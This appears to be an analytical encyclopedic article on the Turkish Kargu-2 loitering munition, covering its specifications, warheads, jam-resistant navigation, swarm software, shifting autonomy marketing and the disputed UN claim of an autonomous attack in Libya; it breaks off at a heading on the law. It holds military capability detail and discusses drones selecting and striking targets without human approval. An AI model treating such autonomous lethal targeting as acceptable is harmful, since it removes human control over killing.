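# STM's Kargu-2 loitering munition: design, autonomy claims and exports

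## What the Kargu is and how it works

The Kargu is a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before diving into a target and exploding. A soldier launches it, searches for a target through its camera and, after finding one, sends it into the dive. By contrast, a missile normally goes to a target that someone has already found, and a larger armed drone drops its bombs and flies home. The Kargu became widely known in 2021, under the name Kargu-2, when a UN panel investigating breaches of the sanctions on Libya named it as an example of a lethal autonomous weapons system, meaning a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. STM rejects that description.

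STM, an Ankara defence company founded in 1991, makes the Kargu. The SSB, the Turkish state's defence procurement agency, owns most of the company. STM reported 850 employees in a 2024 catalogue. Besides small drones, it works on warships, cyber security and satellites.

### Two names, two dates and an order

STM first showed the weapon in 2017 at Expodefensa, an arms fair in Colombia. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) already used "Kargu 2" in its headline and plain "Kargu" further down for the same machine. The numeral later marked an upgrade. According to TWZ's *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export* (2020), STM introduced a first-generation Kargu in 2017, and the improved Kargu-2 began to reach Turkish forces in small numbers in 2019. Air Recognition's *Indigenous kamikaze mini drones delivered to Turkish security forces* listed the improvements as longer endurance,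 higher altitude, more autonomy, less noise and a better target-detection algorithm. STM now markets a single product as Kargu, while much of the press has kept the numeral, but for most purposes the two names mean the same weapon.

The upgrade also explains why sources disagree about when the Kargu entered Turkish service. STM dates it to 2018, both in an export announcement (STM, 2021) and five years later (STM, 2026), as does the defence publisher Janes (2024). The 2020 date comes from Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019), which reported on 30 upgraded drones, and from the head of the SSB, who in January 2020 announced the first Kargu-2 delivery under a new contract. So 2018 fits the original model, and 2020 fits the contract deliveries of the upgraded one. However, STM's *AA TOURS STATE OF THE ART TURKISH UAV MAKER*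 (2020), a June 2020 report on a factory visit by the state news agency Anadolu, says Turkish forces had been using the drone for "roughly a year". Perhaps the 2018 deliveries were few, or for trials.

The size of the Turkish order is uncertain. C4Defence, a Turkish defence magazine, reported in January 2020 that the armed forces would receive 356 Kargu-2s. By June, STM was preparing to deliver "over 500". TWZ could not establish whether that figure included the original 356. If it did not, the total would be above 850.

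### One mission, from launch to dive

The drone measures about 47 by 46 by 21 centimetres when folded, and one soldier can carry and operate it. The soldier can prepare it in less than a minute and controls it with a handheld ground control unit, a rugged tablet with a joystick. The drone takes off vertically, so it needs no runway or launch tube.

It then flies to the search area. STM's product page, *KARGU*, describes this stage as "fully autonomous navigation", in which the operator plans the mission in the control software and does not need to steer. On arrival, the Kargu searches with a day camera with tenfold zoom or an infrared camera that picks out warm objects in the dark. The 2024 catalogue lists separate take-off weights, 7.6 kg with the day camera and 7.8 kg with the infrared one, which suggests that crews at that time fitted one or the other before launch. STM's scout drone,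 the Togan, can also give the search a starting point by estimating a target's coordinates and sending them to a nearby Kargu control station.

According to STM, the operator then chooses the target. Tracking software keeps the camera and the flight path on the chosen object, even if it moves, and the drone dives. The product page gives the maximum dive speed as "~150 km/s", an evident error for 150 km/h, the figure in the brochure version of STM's *KARGU*.

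The operator can also call off the mission. STM lists abort and return-home functions, and its 2021 announcement also lists a self-destruct function. Janes spotted "cancel" and "return" buttons on a control unit in a video of a 2024 exercise. TWZ understood that the operator could redirect the drone or abort an attack as long as the radio link held. A straight 500-metre dive at 150 km/h lasts 12 seconds, so the operator has little time to notice a mistake once the dive has begun.

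The weapon has changed a good deal since its first showing:

| | 2017 | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 6.2 kg | 7.7 kg |
| Endurance | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Range | 5 km | 10 km with an external antenna, 6.5 km without |
| Speed in level flight | 72 km/h (given as the maximum) | 20 m/s, or 72 km/h (given as cruise) |
| Optical zoom | 30× | 10× |

The gain in endurance matters most, because it gives the operator more time to search. At 20 m/s, the drone takes 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes, to reach a search area 10 km away. That leaves 1,300 of the battery's 1,800 seconds, or about 21 minutes, for the search. Reserving another 500 seconds for a possible return flight cuts the search to about 13 minutes. The 2017 model, at its full range of 5 km, would have had under six minutes to search, or less than two if it was to return. These figures assume no wind. If STM's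 cruise figure is airspeed, a headwind of 10 m/s, the strongest for which STM rates the drone, doubles the time of the outward flight.

The catalogue lists the Kargu's 10 km range as "control distance", so the limit is the radio link between operator and drone. Thirty minutes at 20 m/s would carry the drone 36 km, so a better antenna would extend the range but a better battery would not. A Kargu operating without that link could physically fly much farther than 10 km, though what it could do there would depend on its software.

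### What the image processing does

STM says the Kargu's software performs detection, classification, recognition and tracking. Detection finds something that stands out from the background. Classification gives it a label, such as "person" or "vehicle". In military imaging, recognition usually means a finer label, such as "tank" rather than "truck", though STM does not define the term. Tracking follows the same object from one video frame to the next, so that the camera stays on it when the object or the drone moves. Army Recognition listed three of the four tasks as early as 2017, with vehicles and people as the examples.

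None of these is a decision to attack. A drone can label every vehicle on a road and still do nothing until a person touches the screen. The terms that matter in the argument over the Kargu attach to different points of the mission:

- **Autonomous navigation** is flying the route, holding position and returning home without a pilot steering. It has no bearing on who chooses the target.
- **Target tracking** begins after the choice, when software stays locked on an object that a person has picked.
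- **Autonomous target selection** means that the machine itself makes the choice and no human approves it.
- **Human in the loop** (STM writes "man in the loop") means that a person must approve each strike before it happens.

It takes little engineering to go from classifying objects to selecting targets autonomously. A program that can already label an object "vehicle" needs only one more rule, such as "dive at the nearest vehicle", to select targets by itself. A list of the Kargu's image-processing functions therefore shows that it has the functions such a rule would need, but not whether the rule exists. STM has not published the code and controls that would show this.

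TWZ's 2020 article shows how easily these terms are confused. It described a "semi-autonomous mode" in which the operator sends the drone to an area, where it detects and engages targets on its own, though the operator can redirect it or abort. TWZ called this keeping the operator in the loop. By the definition above, it is a weaker form of control, because the operator can veto a strike but does not approve it. Military writers usually call this "on the loop". TWZ gave no source for the mode, which contradicts STM's own description of the strike as a task that the operator performs in full.

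### Warheads and the radio seeker

The Kargu's standard warhead is an anti-personnel type that weighs 1.4 kg and scatters 840 metal fragments. According to Binnie (2024), in *ADEX 2024*, a report for Janes, it was the only warhead available until that year. Earlier reports listed more. TWZ described two others in 2020, one for enclosed spaces and one for light armour, and Shephard Media's *STM’s Kargu passes precision strike test* also counted three types, with an armour-piercing munition still in development. Binnie's account is more credible on what customers could buy, since he saw the weapon at an arms fair and spoke to the company there.

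The armour-piercing warhead finished testing in August 2024. It lets the drone also attack armoured vehicles and fortified positions, according to Defence Industry Europe's *STM successfully tests KARGU loitering munition with armour-piercing warhead*. Soldiers can swap the armour-piercing and anti-personnel warheads in the field, so a small infantry unit with a few Kargus can attack both vehicles and troops in the open. The change has since appeared in export contracts.

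The other addition is a radio-frequency seeker, a passive sensor that locates the source of radio transmissions. With it the drone can look for radars, jammers, or the pilots of FPV drones, which are cheap attack drones flown through a video headset. The seeker's status is a little unclear. STM announced in September 2024 that it had completed the integration, but the product page still lists development as "ongoing". STM (2025) later reported a field test in which a Kargu found an FPV pilot's position from the antenna signals and dived on it "under operator control". The seeker reduces the drone's endurance from 30 minutes to 25.

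STM's 2024 catalogue lists "automatic target selection" among the seeker's features, next to "user-assisted target selection". The phrase may mean only that the receiver picks which of several signals to follow. According to the current brochure, the drone detects emitters autonomously but attacks them "under man-in-the-loop control". Still, a seeker that chooses its own signal is closer to autonomous target selection than anything STM describes the cameras doing.

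### KERKES and flight without satellites

Drones usually find their position from satellite signals such as GPS, which are weak and easy to jam. In August 2019 the SSB gave STM a contract, under the name KERKES, to develop a way of navigating without them, and STM (2022) announced its completion in October 2022. The drone carries an aerial map of the area, and software compares it with what a camera sees below. *IDEF 2025* (Valpolini, 2025) describes a dedicated camera that faces the ground. STM's *GNSS-Independent Navigation* adds that the software combines the pictures with data from motion sensors. With an up-to-date map, the software can work out the drone's true geographic position. Without a map, it can work out only how far and in which direction the drone has moved since take-off, which is enough to navigate by.

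It is less clear how much of this equipment the Kargu itself carries. STM concedes that such equipment often makes a single-use munition too expensive. It proposes putting the equipment on a reconnaissance drone that flies with the munitions and guides them. STM has delivered many Togan reconnaissance drones with KERKES to Turkish security forces. The Kargu's product page mentions a separate new pod and software that allow dive attacks when satellite signals are jammed.

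Jamming can also cut the radio link to the operator, which matters much more for who decides to strike. KERKES was a navigation project, but when STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, announced its completion, he said that "when there is no communication" the system estimates its location from sensor data, "allowing strikes against targets detected by artificial intelligence". An operator can't approve a strike while the link is down, so either a person approved the target before the link failed or nobody did. Güleryüz did not say which he meant. He may have used "communication" loosely to mean only satellite signals, but the 2024 catalogue also claims that drones with KERKES can perform missions "when RF communication is not possible", and RF communication includes the operator's link.

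### The swarm

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange data and divide tasks among themselves. STM's swarm software, listed as BUMİN in the 2024 catalogue, has no central controller. Each drone runs the same kind of software and communicates with the others, so the loss of one does not stop the rest. The drones can form up and hold formation, avoid collisions, scan an area together and break into sub-groups by mission or warhead. Drones can also join or leave in flight. The software divides tasks among the drones and performs "target prioritization", which means ranking the objects they have found. These functions come close to a complete chain from finding a target to assigning a drone to it, although ranking targets is still short of attacking them.

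STM worked on swarming for years before it showed much in public. In June 2020 it spoke of exercises with up to 20 Kargus and expected to offer full swarming within 12 to 18 months. Its most detailed demonstration before it used live warheads was a video released at an Istanbul arms fair in July 2025 (STM, 2025). In the video, six Kargus take off together and fly in formation, exchanging data. They detect a mock enemy vehicle and a group of mock personnel. The three drones with anti-personnel warheads then dive toward the personnel, while the three with armour-piercing warheads go for the vehicle. STM says the system matches drones to types of target "autonomously".

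The video is decent evidence that six drones can fly together, split up and dive at two different targets on a test range. The footage does little to establish how they split up, because a viewer cannot tell whether the software found the targets or an engineer had entered their positions beforehand. It also does not show how many attempts came before the one filmed, how the swarm would behave around civilians or decoys, or whether and where a human approved the strike. STM's account of the footage mentions no operator and calls the targets "designated" without saying who designated them, but a person could have pressed a button off camera.

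STM gave more detail about its next test. *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026) reports that 20 Kargus with live anti-personnel warheads flew to a range at Polatlı, near Ankara, under one operator. They divided themselves among three targets and attacked simultaneously "upon a single operator command". The operator gave this command after the drones had split up and before they dived. Since one command released all 20 drones, whether it amounted to approval of each strike depends on what the operator could see and change beforehand, such as which drone was going where. An operator who had checked all three targets on the screen would be meaningfully in the loop, unlike one who saw only a message that the swarm was ready.

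TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike*, an analysis in the Turkish defence press, interpreted the test as "man-on-the-loop", meaning that a human defines and supervises the mission but need not approve each engagement. It noted that STM had not disclosed how much the operator influences any change of targets in flight, or what the swarm does if communication fails after launch. TurDef guessed that the drones would continue their last assigned mission.

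Two more demonstrations with live warheads followed in 2026, both with 20 Kargus and one operator. After the May exercise, Güleryüz spoke of the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". In October, the swarm split into two groups of ten and struck targets standing in for enemy infantry, according to Kartal's (2026) report for Anadolu, *STM’nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu*. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, argues that what people now call swarms are best described as one operator running many platforms. That description fits what STM has shown of the Kargu reasonably well, but it doesn't specify how much of the target selection the operator does.

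## What STM and Turkish officials say about who decides to strike

STM now says that an operator performs every Kargu strike. In the drone's first years on the market, the company sold it as "autonomous" and rarely said which part of the mission was autonomous.

### The early marketing

STM ThinkTech, the company's think tank, published a short Turkish text on STM's attack drones around the end of 2017. It wrote that the Kargu was first shown in May 2017 at IDEF, an Istanbul arms fair, which would mean the drone did not debut at Expodefensa in Colombia. The think tank called the Kargu an "autonomous" rotary-wing attack drone, but it used the same word for the Togan, a scout drone that does not carry out strikes, so the label alone was not a claim about choosing targets.

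STM's product text went further. MilitaryLeak's reprint, *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (June 2018), says that one soldier can operate the drone "in both autonomous and manual modes". It lists "autonomous and precise hit" and "joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit" as features, and says that onboard machine learning helps the drone respond to fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and people. The text doesn't say who picks the target. "Tracking, steering & hit" sounds like a dive onto an object that someone has already chosen, in which case "manual" would mean that the operator steers the dive by hand. But a buyer could have read the text as a promise that the drone would also find the target.

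Press reports repeated the language. When STM won the contract for 356 upgraded drones, Daily Sabah's *Hundreds of new generation kamikaze mini drones to join security forces* (2019) described them as having an "autonomous precision strike capability". C4Defence used nearly the same phrase in April 2020 when it reported a delivery that the SSB had announced.

Daily Sabah also mentioned two ways of aiming the drone, by coordinates or by imaging. In the coordinates mode, a person enters a position and the drone flies there and attacks. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, called this "autonomously fire-and-forget", according to Biometric Update's *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio*. Such a strike could go ahead without a radio link after launch, but the drone would not be selecting its target autonomously, because a person chose the place. The danger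 is that somebody else may be there when the drone arrives.

### Face recognition

By September 2019, Murat İkinci, then STM's chief executive, had told the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet that all the drones in a Kargu squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition, as Daily Sabah reported at the time. Later accounts often date the claim to June 2020, when Forbes repeated it. According to Turkish Minute, a news site that relayed the Forbes article, Forbes took the claim to suggest that the drone could seek out particular people. İkinci's reported remarks did not include that claim.

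The remark itself is open to doubt. In the same report, İkinci gives the drones' weight as "less than 70 kilograms" and their range as 15 km. The Kargu weighed about 7 kg, and STM was still listing a range of 5 km a year later. The report also describes 30 of the drones destroying "an entire brigade and warship". These errors arose either in the interview or in the retelling. The product texts of 2018 and 2020 list object detection, classification and tracking, but not face recognition.

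If the function did exist, it would make it less clear who decides to strike. An operator could choose the target by loading a photograph, but the software would then identify a man in a courtyard as the man in the photograph. Unless a person checked the match before the dive, no human would have approved that strike.

In about 2019, STM's think tank, STM ThinkTech, published an essay that discusses the risk of autonomous weapons misidentifying targets. *Drone Ordusu Cepheye Gidiyor* ("The drone army is going to the front") opens with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about small drones that recognise faces and kill. The essay calls drone armies technically possible and only a matter of time. It also describes a 2016 test in which a drone's software mistook a minaret for a person aiming a weapon, and asks whether a system that identifies enemies by their uniforms would shoot a child in similar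 clothes. It promotes the Kargu as one of STM's "autonomous drone systems" but does not claim that the drone picks its own targets.

### The denials of 2021

In March 2021 a UN panel named the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapons system, and by June the story had been reported worldwide. STM's head, Güleryüz, responded in an interview with Nikkei Asia, which the EurAsian Times relayed. Güleryüz said that an attack requires "a manual operator pressing a button", and that the operator can cancel at any time before the drone strikes. According to Güleryüz, the drone uses autonomy only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". Güleryüz said "we are not there yet" about more advanced autonomy, and added that STM thinks a human should be in the loop for ethical reasons.

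This is a good answer to most of the early marketing, because a drone can fly itself and label what it sees without being able to attack on its own. It fits the phrase "autonomous hit" less well. Güleryüz's list of autonomous functions omits the final dive, in which software keeps the drone on its target, perhaps because he counted that as navigation.

In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of the SSB, says of autonomous attack that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". He says Turkey does not use it because its forces never engage a target that "cannot be 100% determined" and have a clear procedure for giving the final order. He adds that navigation to the target also happens under human control, although Güleryüz called navigation autonomous. The two statements may not conflict, since a person can supervise a drone that steers itself.

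The two men's statements about capability are harder to reconcile. Güleryüz's "not there yet" suggests that the technology was missing, while Demir said Turkey could field it. Güleryüz may have been talking about the product STM was selling, and Demir about what Turkish industry could build if asked. Güleryüz may also have meant that the technology was not yet good enough to trust, in which case a version that worked badly could have existed. Neither man said whether anyone had tested a Kargu in such a mode.

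Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* conflates two denials. According to the headline, STM denied that the drone can strike autonomously, but in the opening sentence the company denies only that the drone did so in Libya. These denials differ because a weapon might have the capability and never have used it.

Demir mostly described a policy of human approval rather than a technical barrier that would stop soldiers from striking without it. A commander can suspend a policy in an afternoon, whereas removing a technical barrier requires someone with access to the code to change the software, though the change may be small. The policy was that of the Turkish armed forces, so it doesn't bind a foreign army that buys the drone. Demir's standard of full certainty is also a weak safeguard, because no camera or analyst achieves it and in practice somebody decides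 that the identification is good enough.

The button Güleryüz describes could be a technical barrier if the software cannot start a dive until someone presses it. STM has not explained whether the software requires this step in every mode or whether a customer can disable it.

### "Man in the loop"

By September 2024 STM had standard wording for the operator's role. STM's *KARGU Carrying Armour-Piercing Warhead Hits Target with Pinpoint Accuracy* (2024) says, under the heading "'Man-in-the-Loop' Principle", that the drone navigates automatically and destroys targets "spotted by the operator", who can choose to strike after confirming the target's location. STM's June 2025 release, *Second Export Success of KARGU with Armour-Piercing Warhead* (2025), again describes the drone as "completely under the control of the operator" but omits the phrase "spotted by the operator".

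STM made its broadest claim of operator control on 16 January 2026, when it announced a sale to an unnamed country in both NATO and the EU. In *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026), STM says that the Kargu and the smaller, fixed-wing Alpagu work entirely under operator control "for target detection and engagement". Its 2026 product page says that the strike is "fully performed by the operator". Taken literally, that overstates the operator's role, because the software tracks the target.

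STM's current brochure has much the same introduction as the product page but omits the sentence saying that the operator performs the strike. It mentions the man in the loop only in connection with the radio seeker. STM says that this seeker finds the transmitter and the operator then uses the camera to steer the drone towards it.

### Did STM tone its language down?

sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (November 2020) reprinted a version of the product text four months before the UN report.

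| | MilitaryLeak, June 2018 | sUAS News, November 2020 | STM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone" | "Rotary Wing Attack Drone" | "Rotary Wing Loitering Munition System" |
| Modes | "autonomous and manual" | "autonomous and manual" | None listed; "fully autonomous navigation" |
| Strike | "Autonomous and precise hit" | "Autonomous and Precise Hit" | "Precision Strike" |
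| Tracking | "Joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit" | "Tracking Moving Targets" | "Optical Guidance and Target Tracking" |
| Algorithms | "autonomous dispatch and operation" | "Navigation and Control" | "navigation and flight control" |
| Operator's role in the strike | Not stated | Not stated | "fully performed by the operator" |

STM began toning down the text before the UN report. By November 2020 it had removed "autonomous" from the drone's description and from the lines on tracking and algorithms. The text still mentioned the autonomous mode and the "autonomous and precise hit" at that point, but STM removed these later. The controversy over Libya could explain only the later cuts. The earlier cuts don't show that the drone had lost any functions, since Daily Sabah reported in 2019 that the upgraded model had more autonomy than the old one. The web address of STM's product page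 still contains the words "autonomous tactical multi-rotor attack UAV".

STM has since called strikes autonomous even when a person ordered them, which helps to show what "autonomous hit" originally meant. In July 2025 STM quoted Güleryüz as calling the Kargu with a radio seeker "fully autonomous" and saying, in the same statement, that it had dived on its target "under operator control". STM first reported that the drones in its January 2026 swarm test attacked on an operator's command. Four months later, in a Turkish press release, STM (2026) wrote that the swarm in this test had hit its targets "autonomously" under the control of one operator.

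Given this evidence, the 2018 text probably describes a drone that flies and dives by itself onto a target that a person has picked. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from years later and because TWZ, in 2020, described a mode in which the Kargu finds and engages targets on its own. The 2018 text contained no promise that the drone would choose its targets, but it left that possibility open at a time when the word "autonomous" helped sales. STM ruled it out only later.

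The same habit makes STM's recent claims hard to interpret. At the May 2026 exercise, Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". The Turkish release has the same phrase, so the wording is not a translation error. As STM uses the term, though, it could describe an attack that an operator had ordered.

### One operator, twenty drones

It is much less clear how the man-in-the-loop principle applies to a swarm whose drones rank targets and share them out than to one drone with one target. None of STM's releases on the swarm demonstrations of July 2025, January 2026 and May 2026 mentions the principle, but all three say that each drone can make its own decisions. The Turkish text of the January release, *Türkiye'de Bir İlk* (2026), adds that drones can carry out "autonomous engagement" according to the type of target, where the English has only "engage accordingly". Eleven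 days before that release, STM had told European readers that the operator controls both detection and engagement.

In the January test, STM chose to release 20 drones against three targets with a single command. Approving each drone separately would have taken 20 decisions, and approving each target would have taken three. Either would have been practical. If a check takes ten seconds, 20 checks take 200 seconds of a 30-minute flight, and the software could hold the approved drones back until all of them were ready to dive together.

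Approving a whole mission gives an operator much less control than approving each drone or each target. According to Kartal, the swarm in the October 2026 exercise took off after the enemy infantry had been detected, and the drones then detected, classified and shared targets among themselves. If the operator's last decision was the order to launch, the operator approved an attack on infantry in an area, and the drones determined which objects on the ground were the infantry.

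The differences between approving a target, a drone and a whole mission matter most when something changes in flight. Suppose an operator has approved ten drones for a vehicle and ten for a group of soldiers, and the enemy shoots down four of the drones sent to the vehicle. İkinci said in 2019 that other Kargus would take over a lost drone's "preset mission". If four drones switch from the soldiers to the vehicle, approval by target would still cover them, but approval by drone would require the operator to confirm them again. If the swarm instead finds a second vehicle that nobody has reviewed, only approval of the whole mission would cover an attack on it, and the swarm would be selecting that target autonomously. STM lists "dynamic mission updates" among the swarm's functions but has not said whether a new target needs a new command.

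## Use in Syria and Libya, and the dispute over an autonomous attack

### Syria

There is very little public evidence that Turkey has used the Kargu in Syria. Turkish forces probably had some by early 2020, when they fought the Syrian army in Idlib, so they could have used them there. But the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes that campaign as the largest deployment yet of two much bigger armed drones, the Anka-S and the Bayraktar TB2. Bode and Watts (2023), two scholars who study autonomous weapons, list Syria among the recent wars in which armies used loitering munitions, but their list covers every make. Nobody seems to have published a date, place or target for a Kargu strike in Syria. A small drone that infantry carry would leave fewer traces than an air campaign, so the lack of reports does not prove much either way.

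### What the UN Panel wrote about Libya

In April 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). Turkey signed a military agreement with the GNA that November and sent it advisers, air defences and drones, while the United Arab Emirates and Russia backed Haftar. On 27 March 2020 the GNA announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli.

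The claim that Kargus attacked on their own comes from paragraphs 63 and 64 of the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

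Because of the "or", the Panel's sentence would still be true if TB2s, which pilots fly from the ground, had carried out every attack on the convoys. The sentence about connectivity describes how the weapons were programmed, not what any of them did. A drone that does not require a data link may still have one, with an operator watching the video and giving the order to attack. Even a drone without a link isn't necessarily choosing targets. It may be flying to coordinates or diving on something an operator has already picked. Only the word "find" clearly implies that the weapons looked for targets themselves.

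The Panel gave no place, date or victim for any Kargu attack. In the same report, it documented the 4 January 2020 strike on the Tripoli Military Academy far more thoroughly, with a numbered list of 26 dead students and a Libyan technical report that identified the missile from its fragments as a Chinese-made Blue Arrow 7. The paragraphs on the Kargu were instead meant to explain how breaches of the arms embargo had changed the course of the war.

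The Kargu attack on retreating troops more likely took place in April or May 2020 than in March, the month given by most news stories but not by the Panel. The GNA announced its offensive only on 27 March, and Haftar's forces retreated over the following ten weeks. In its table of arms transfers, the Panel gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu transfer, but the drones may have arrived well before then.

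As paragraph 64 reads, the "significant casualties" were Pantsir S-1s, the air-defence vehicles that the Emirates had supplied to Haftar. Some readers have misread the phrase as referring to people.

It is unclear who told the Panel about the drones. Trimble's Aviation Week article, *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, reported that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. Footnote 47 does cite one, but it follows a later sentence about Koral, a Turkish jamming system, and the Panel's table also cites confidential sources for Koral. The sentences on the Kargu have no footnote and refer only to annex 30, a one-page infographic from a series that the Panel used to document arms transfers. Footnote 43 gives the sources for the whole section: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's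 own analysis and social media commentary. The word "find" could have come from any of them, so the claim may rest on more than one source, or on something weaker than a confidential source.

The Harpy, an Israeli-made loitering munition also listed in the Panel's table, fits the description better than the Kargu. It can circle for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects, without a person choosing the target. On 6 April 2020 the Panel identified the transfer of a Harpy to the GNA's side, without naming a country responsible. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, notes that Turkey's air force had Israeli-made loitering munitions. The Panel wrote of "autonomous weapons systems" in the plural, so perhaps it extended to the Kargu a description that was true of the Harpy. This is a guess, but the Panel chose the Kargu as its example, and a weapon that homes in on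 radars would be useless against most supply convoys, which both make the guess less likely.

### How the claim grew

The report came out in March 2021, but the press did not cover the passage until late May, when New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists picked it up. The Bulletin article, by Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism, was headlined "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly".

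Other outlets were less careful. On 29 May Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers", and added "if confirmed" only afterwards. It also cut the word "remotely" from the Panel's phrase, quoting it as "hunted down and ... engaged". The Panel had attributed the attacks to ordinary armed drones "or" autonomous weapons. On 1 June the technology site CNET left the ordinary drones out of its quotation, so autonomous weapons appeared to be the only attackers. Slashdot reposted the CNET story as *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, made the same cut with an ellipsis in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*.

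The US radio network NPR quoted the passage in full in a story carried by Connecticut Public (2021). It noted that the Panel did not explicitly report any deaths, but it also said that an autonomous weapon had "made its wartime debut". By 3 June, bne IntelliNews had published *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021), a headline that raised the possibility of a killing although no victim was known.

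More sober accounts also contained errors. A sceptical article in The Verge, a technology site, said that Haftar's forces had suffered the "significant casualties" that the Panel attributed to the Pantsirs. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, as part of a teaching case for the Red Cross. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* quoted the Panel as describing the drones with the phrase "autonomous mode", which occurs in neither paragraph. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cited the Panel for "one of the first documented cases" of such weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control, and misdated the event to 2021. None of these accounts added any evidence from Libya.

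### Did an autonomous attack take place?

The best evidence for an autonomous attack is the Panel's own account. Its members had confidential military sources and said that they relied on corroborated evidence. In the same paragraph, they wrote that the GNA's side "probably" had Anka drones, but they did not qualify "programmed" in the same way. STM was then advertising an autonomous mode, and the GNA's side had a military reason to use one. Koral was jamming Haftar's drones, and because heavy jamming can also disrupt friendly radio links, a weapon that needs no link would be useful. Stop Killer Robots treats the use of autonomous weapons in Libya as a fact that the Panel revealed. Kallenborn told The Verge, more cautiously, that the Panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attacks.

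STM and Ankara deny that the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously, saying that an operator must order each strike and that Turkish forces follow a strict procedure. The best argument for their denial is that the Panel named no incident that someone could check. An accusation this serious should include at least one. However, the Panel did not say who operated the Kargus, and if Libyan soldiers did, the Turkish procedure may not have bound them.

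*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says it is "impossible to say" whether the attack crossed the threshold. It suggests that the drones could probably tell people from cars but lacked other features of full autonomy, which would make them "not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons". Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, also takes no position on what happened. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), written for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, he notes that the Panel did not say for certain that unsupervised drones had killed anyone, though he describes the Kargu-2 as capable of selecting human targets. In an interview for George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn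 similarly said that the Kargu can attack people autonomously but that nobody knows whether it did.

Those who say it is unknown whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya are right. But they too readily accept that the weapon can do so, since the public evidence for that is mainly STM's marketing.

### What would settle it

To test whether the Kargu could attack without a command, an engineer would need a drone and control unit from 2020 with the software that the GNA's side used, because an update can add or remove a mode. If the drone dived at a target without a command, Güleryüz's statement that the technology was "not there yet" would be wrong, at least for that version. UNIDIR warns that even examining a weapon's insides does not always reveal what it can do. It also gives little weight to a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence or a user's denials, and considers the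 two about equally credible.

The Panel's statement that the weapons "were programmed" is the only public evidence that anyone switched on an autonomous mode in Libya. Eyewitnesses could not help much because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu looks the same in either mode. Better evidence would be flight logs and mission files from the control unit, recordings of the radio link, or testimony from the soldiers who launched the drones. Turkey and the Libyan units it supported are most likely to have these. The Panel complained that Turkey had either not replied or not given detailed information about arms supplies.

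It is unclear whether a Kargu hit anyone in Libya, either autonomously or under human control. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Wreckage next to a damaged truck, warhead fragments and dated hospital records could together establish a hit. They would not show whether an operator or the drone's software chose the target, unless the drone's memory survived the explosion.

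Haftar's side was an obvious source of such evidence, but its liaison officer did not answer the Panel's letters. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022), the Panel made its first visit to eastern Libya since 2015 in September 2021, six months after it had published the claim. The Panel also revisited older cases in that report, adding 26 arms transfers it had not reported before and attributing two it had left open. The report's chapter on the arms embargo does not mention the Kargu or an autonomous attack, so the Panel neither strengthened nor withdrew the claim there.

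Even complete evidence might not settle the dispute. Suppose the logs showed that operators had selected trucks on their screens and then lost the radio link, and that the drones had finished their dives alone. The Panel's sentence about connectivity would be accurate, but the drones would only have been tracking targets that a person had chosen. UNIDIR compares a drone that only locks on and tracks to a heat-seeking missile. The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon, from a US defence department directive, also excludes such a drone. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) explains that the definition depends on whether a system can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator.

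If the operators had chosen only a stretch of road and the software had picked the trucks, the US definition would cover the attack. It might still fall in a grey zone under UNIDIR's analysis, which associates true autonomy with further abilities, such as ranking objectives or applying the legal principles of war. A broad definition also weakens the claim that Libya was a first, because Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, has always chosen which radars to attack. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point in the NPR story, saying that armies had used loitering munitions for a while and that she could not see why this case had attracted so much attention.

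### The law

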